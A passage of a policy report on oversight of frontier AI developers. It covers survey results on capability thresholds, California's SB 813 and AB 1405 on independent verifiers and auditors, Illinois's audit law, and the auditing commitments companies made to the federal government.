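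Company staff and other respondents disagreed most about whether some thresholds should use training compute. Company staff tended to oppose using compute to select models for further scrutiny (−0.17), while the others tended to support it (0.79). Company staff were also less supportive of a requirement to notify an independent public body when a model exceeds a capability threshold (0.50 against 1.33).

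These differences between sectors are weak evidence. With 98 statements, about five would look significant by chance. The published averages are also consistent with groups of only 12 and 33 people, so the comparison may rest on very few answers.

The survey has other limits. Most of the 379 people invited came from the expert network of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. Fewer than half took part. The organisers didn't ask them directly whether thresholds were a good idea, which may have made the group look more favourable to thresholds than it was. Even so, the agreement on outside verification is strong, and companies' incentives have changed little since 2024.

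### Who would check the scores

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes the approach behind California's SB 53, in which companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence, and public bodies check their claims. This approach depends on having people who can do the checking. New York and Illinois have adopted similar laws.

California passed two laws in September 2026 to create such a profession. SB 813 gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to set up a process for designating "independent verification organizations" (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). A company can pay one of these organisations the market rate to assess its model, but the payment can't depend on the result, and the organisation must reach its conclusions free of the company's control.

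Paying assessors a fixed fee removes the direct reward for a favourable report, but a company can still choose a lenient assessor and drop a strict one the following year. The state could prevent this by collecting a fee from every company and assigning the assessors itself.

SB 813 gives these organisations no right to see a company's models, data or test records, so their access depends on what the company agrees to in the contract. Companies do not have to hire one. Each organisation must report to the state every year on its own methods, funding and governance, but does not have to include the results for any particular model.

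CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) shows that under an early draft of the law, if a certified model injured someone, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the victim proved otherwise. In the final law, an audit is relevant evidence but doesn't settle the case. This change makes a certificate less valuable, which gives companies less reason to cheat for one but may also leave them with little reason to seek one.

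The other law, AB 1405, creates a state registry for auditors who assess whether AI systems comply with state law, and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity. An earlier version included enrolment fees to cover the state's costs and a website where people could report misconduct by auditors, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. The Governor of California has ordered agencies to fast-track both laws.

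Illinois's SB 315 requires annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, 2026) describes it as the first state law to do so.

The federal government is relying on voluntary commitments with a much earlier deadline. Reuters reported in December 2026 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December. The companies choose the auditors and will presumably pay them. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so the companies will have to hire the auditors before anyone knows exactly what they should check.

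Auditors will depend heavily on those contracts to detect selective reporting. An auditor who sees only the final scores can check the arithmetic but can't tell whether a company hid four worse results. That requires the log of every test run, the scores of versions the company dropped, and the computing bills, which would reveal runs missing from the log.
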